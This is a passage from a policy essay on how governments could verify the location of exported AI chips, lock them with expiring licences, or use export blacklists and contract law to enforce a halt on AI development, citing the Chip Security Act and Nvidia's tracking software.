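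Since the signal has to travel both ways, the chip can be no farther away than:

maximum distance = signal speed × response time / 2

Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a message over fibre and receives a reply 5 milliseconds later, the chip is within 500 kilometres, which is consistent with Kuala Lumpur. A cheat might have a faster connection than fibre, but no signal can exceed the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip must be within 750 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

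A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion also causes delays. An owner could delay the reply on purpose, but that would only make the chip look farther away. The owner would gain more by extracting the chip's secret key and having another machine near the landmark server answer for it.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An unexplained delay of a third of a millisecond is enough to cause an error that large. Officials could detect that the firm's servers had gone to China, but not whether the firm had moved them from its office to a monitored facility across town.

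The servers could also stop replying. The firm might have unplugged them, or it might have disconnected them from the internet and kept training a model. Officials would at least learn which building to visit, and much sooner than they would from a report every 90 days. But somebody would still have to go there, and the Malaysian government would have to let them in.

### Nvidia's tracking software

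Nvidia already sells a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers, and it sends data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud. NVIDIA (2026) has published the program's source code so that customers can check what it does. Jacobs explains in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software can show where a chip is but cannot disable it or change how it works.

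Nvidia's location-verification software was originally optional for customers. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software at non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent AI chips to outside customers, so that these companies could verify their chips' location for BIS audits. Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to an operator that declined.

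The Malaysian firm might not have to install the software if it uses its servers only for its own work. Nvidia also supports the signed proof of identity only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the firm's H100s, according to Voltgrid News. Developers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, but it would take much more work to build a service that an unwilling owner cannot avoid.

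### The Chip Security Act

Congress was close to requiring such checks by law in late 2026. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. Bloomberg reporter Eastland said that by December 4 congressional leaders had approved including the act in the annual defence bill with few changes. The bill's final text had not yet appeared, and Congress still had to pass the bill.

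The fullest recent version is the one that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed to the House in June. It allows several kinds of mechanism:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually American, that it still controls the chips and can account for all of them;
- location checks using landmark servers;
- anything else that shows with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip.

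A chip could therefore satisfy the law without containing any tracking technology. The deadlines run from the day the Act becomes law.

| Deadline | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on the mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | Publish draft regulations |
| 1 year | Issue the final rule and require mechanisms on exported chips |
| 2 years | Complete the first study of stronger mechanisms |
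| 2 years after that study | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses to |

If the Chip Security Act became law in December 2026, the basic requirement could take effect as late as December 2027 and the stronger one around the end of 2030. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the version a House committee approved in March 2026 with the original from May 2025, which allowed only 180 days for the basic requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move chips before inspectors arrived.

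The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March as untested and potentially infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, later said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, argues that the industry's position is circular, because trade associations want proof that tracking works worldwide before anyone may deploy it worldwide.

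Nvidia's decision to impose its own software on foreign cloud companies makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. Two sources told Reuters that Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres. Google has no reason to falsify that tracking, but a firm defying a halt would have every reason to deceive Google or Nvidia. The industry may be right that nobody has tested these methods against determined cheating on a large scale.

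The Act would help with a surrender clause mainly by letting the Commerce Department keep a list of exported chips, with the location and user of each. Rehman thinks this list should be compulsory, partly because a future treaty would need it.

In other ways, the Act does not fit a halt well. Its mechanisms are meant to detect chips going to countries such as China, and a server that stays in Kuala Lumpur after its owner refuses to surrender it has not been diverted. Servers delivered before the requirement begins would be exempt until somebody exported or transferred them again. Huizenga's text also makes clear that it does not direct the Commerce Department to require a "kill switch", a limit on where a chip will work, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not forbid the department from using other powers to require these, but an official who tried would struggle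 to present them as what Congress wanted.

### Chips that stop without a new licence

An operating licence that expires would put more pressure on the owner. Before running at full speed, the chip checks for a digital licence containing the chip's serial number, an expiry date and a signature that only the issuer can produce. When the licence expires, the chip slows down or stops. The server does not need a constant internet connection, because an employee could download a new licence elsewhere and carry it there.

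During a halt, the issuer would not renew licences for owners who refused to surrender or relocate their chips. Their servers would then be worth little more than the parts, so even a modest refundable deposit might persuade them to give the servers up.

An owner who renewed a licence the day before the halt could keep using the chips until it expired, so the licence's length matters. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use, a prohibited training run takes 16 H100s about two years, or roughly 11,700 days of work by one chip. With 30 days left on a licence, 64 chips could complete about a sixth of such a run, while 1,000 chips could finish one in 12 days. Monthly renewal might be enough for small owners, but owners of large clusters would have to renew about once a week.

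Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers made a detailed case for such controls in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security. They pointed out that leading chips already had many of the necessary parts, such as checks that reject unauthorised firmware (the basic software inside a chip). But they thought these parts needed years more development before anyone could rely on them against a skilled attacker.

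Companies have since built more tools for tracking chips than for stopping them from working. Some existing products work much like an expiring licence. Intel has sold server processors with some features locked until the customer pays. Nvidia's software for sharing one chip among several virtual machines slows down without a valid licence, though an owner can avoid this by running the chip without that software. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip and a check before the chip could connect.

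Most chips already in use were not designed to need permission to run. Nvidia could perhaps add a licence check to some of them through new firmware, but the owner would have to install it. A firm that meant to keep its servers would leave the old firmware in place, and the servers would continue to work. The lock is therefore useful only if it is active when the chip leaves the factory, so, like the surrender clause, it does not cover chips already sold without it.

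A remote lock has already kept stolen equipment from working in another country. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth almost $5 million from a dealer in Melitopol, Ukraine, and drove some of it to Chechnya. The dealer's staff locked the machines remotely, so nobody could use them for the harvest, though the thieves could still have sold the parts. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment, could remotely disable its most advanced machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

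### Locks that fail

Nvidia's experience suggests that owners will try hard to remove a lock. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency. Within weeks it accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one card, and by 2022 outside programmers had bypassed it completely. Those owners wanted a few extra dollars a day, while a government that wanted to train a leading AI model could afford a laboratory to work on the lock and would have the chips for as long as it needed.

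A better lock would be part of the chip's circuits, so that removing it damaged the chip. It would also have to fail safely. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences to everyone, and an attacker who blocked renewals could shut down computers that hospitals and banks rely on. A mistake could do similar harm, as in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

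Designers could reduce these risks by requiring several organisations to sign each licence, spreading expiry dates over the month, and letting a chip with an expired licence run slowly instead of stopping. A slowed chip could still answer a hospital's queries but would be much less useful for training. These precautions would also make the system easier to exploit, because a firm with enough slowed chips would still have a useful cluster.

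### Cutting off new chips, updates and repairs

If the chips have no lock, the United States can still threaten the firm's future supplies. It usually does this through the Entity List, a BIS blacklist of companies that American and many foreign suppliers may not serve without a licence. BIS can add a company to the list without a foreign judge's approval.

The best example of its power is a similar order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department banned American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years because ZTE had broken the terms of an earlier settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month, ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. By July it had paid a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and agreed to let American-approved monitors into the company. The government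 then lifted the ban.

Huawei withstood US restrictions much longer than ZTE did. BIS put it on the Entity List in 2019 and tightened the restrictions in 2020, and Huawei lost most of its foreign phone business as a result. It wrote its own operating system, bought more from Chinese suppliers, and by 2023 was selling a phone with an advanced chip made in China. Huawei was richer than ZTE and had more technology of its own. It also received no comparable offer to end the restrictions, so it had good reason to spend its money on replacing American suppliers.

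The Malaysian firm would be closer to ZTE, since it cannot make its own chips. If it rents out its 64 chips for about $1.7 million a year and never plans to buy more, a blacklisting might do it little harm. If it expects to buy 640 newer ones, refusing to comply would put a much bigger business at risk than the one it was protecting. The threat of blacklisting would hardly affect a company set up for smuggling. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Transformer that smugglers often re-export chips to China through a shell company in Malaysia or another third country, which then disappears.

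A halt would also weaken the threat of a cutoff if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to every country outside the agreement. The firm would then gain little by complying, just as Russia would have gained little by returning its leased airliners. American officials should therefore promise in the clause that a buyer who complies can still get chips for permitted uses.

Withholding updates and repairs would work slowly, because the firm could keep some servers running with parts from the others. Chipmaking machines need much more help from their manufacturers, which is why the Match Act, a companion to the Chip Security Act, targets maintenance. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China. The version cleared in December would instead require American permission for that work, according to Eastland. A country whose own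 chip factories depended on that permission would have a strong reason to collect 64 chips from a local firm.

### Buyers who do not trust the chips

A foreign government might not accept chips that the United States can switch off, even if it supports a halt. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia made for Chinese customers. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. It compared such features to the Clipper chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s that gave the government a way to listen in. A researcher found a flaw in the Clipper chip's design in 1994, and it soon failed.

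Chinese officials later discouraged companies from buying several Nvidia chips. They also wanted to help Chinese chipmakers, so it is hard to know how much fear of a back door influenced them. But the United States had only discussed tracking at that point. An announced off-switch would give rival suppliers a strong sales argument.

How much this matters depends on what buyers can get instead. In late 2026 Huawei and other Chinese companies could not match Nvidia's best chips or make nearly as many, and the BIS warning about Huawei's chips would deter some buyers. That could change over the life of a surrender clause. Huizenga's text allows for this by letting the Commerce Department waive the chip-security requirements if they unduly burden American companies and enough foreign chips are available without them. A waiver would protect Nvidia's sales, but officials would lose track of new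 chips just as the market became harder to control.

Buyers might accept a lock that no single country controlled. If a treaty body issued the licences and Malaysia had a vote, the Malaysian government would worry less about losing computers in an unrelated trade dispute. Malaysia could also insist on a guaranteed minimum of computing for essential services. But the United States would have to give up the power to act alone, and that power may be what some American supporters of an off-switch want.

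### Whether a disabled chip must be paid for

Suppose instead that the 64 chips are still with the American company and the government orders Nvidia to stop renewing their licences. The company keeps its servers, but they no longer work. The closest Supreme Court case is probably *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), about gold mines that the government closed in 1942 so that miners would take more useful wartime jobs. The Court ruled against the owners, holding that there was no taking because the government had not occupied, used or taken possession of the mines or their equipment.

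The government could say the same about a server that stays in its owner's building, and the Court in *Horne* accepted that new rules may leave personal property worthless. The government would therefore have a better chance of avoiding payment if it disabled the chips than if it collected them. But the gold mines reopened after the war. If officials permanently destroyed the chips' ability to run, the company could cite Judge Smith's reasoning in the bump-stock litigation that an order to destroy property can be a physical taking. A temporary, reversible shutdown would be much safer legally.

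A private supplier may also have a right to disable equipment. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a lender may disable a defaulting borrower's equipment without going to court, if it does so without breaching the peace. A lessor has a similar right. If the duty to surrender the servers were secured by a filed claim on them, an owner who refused would be in default, and the supplier could arguably let the licence lapse on that basis.

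These are American rules, and a Malaysian court would probably apply its own law to servers in Malaysia. It could treat the shutdown as a breach of contract, and interfering with someone's computer without permission is a crime there under the Computer Crimes Act 1997. The supplier would have a reasonable defence if the firm had agreed to the lock in writing before delivery, but a poor one if the supplier had added it later in what it described as a routine update.
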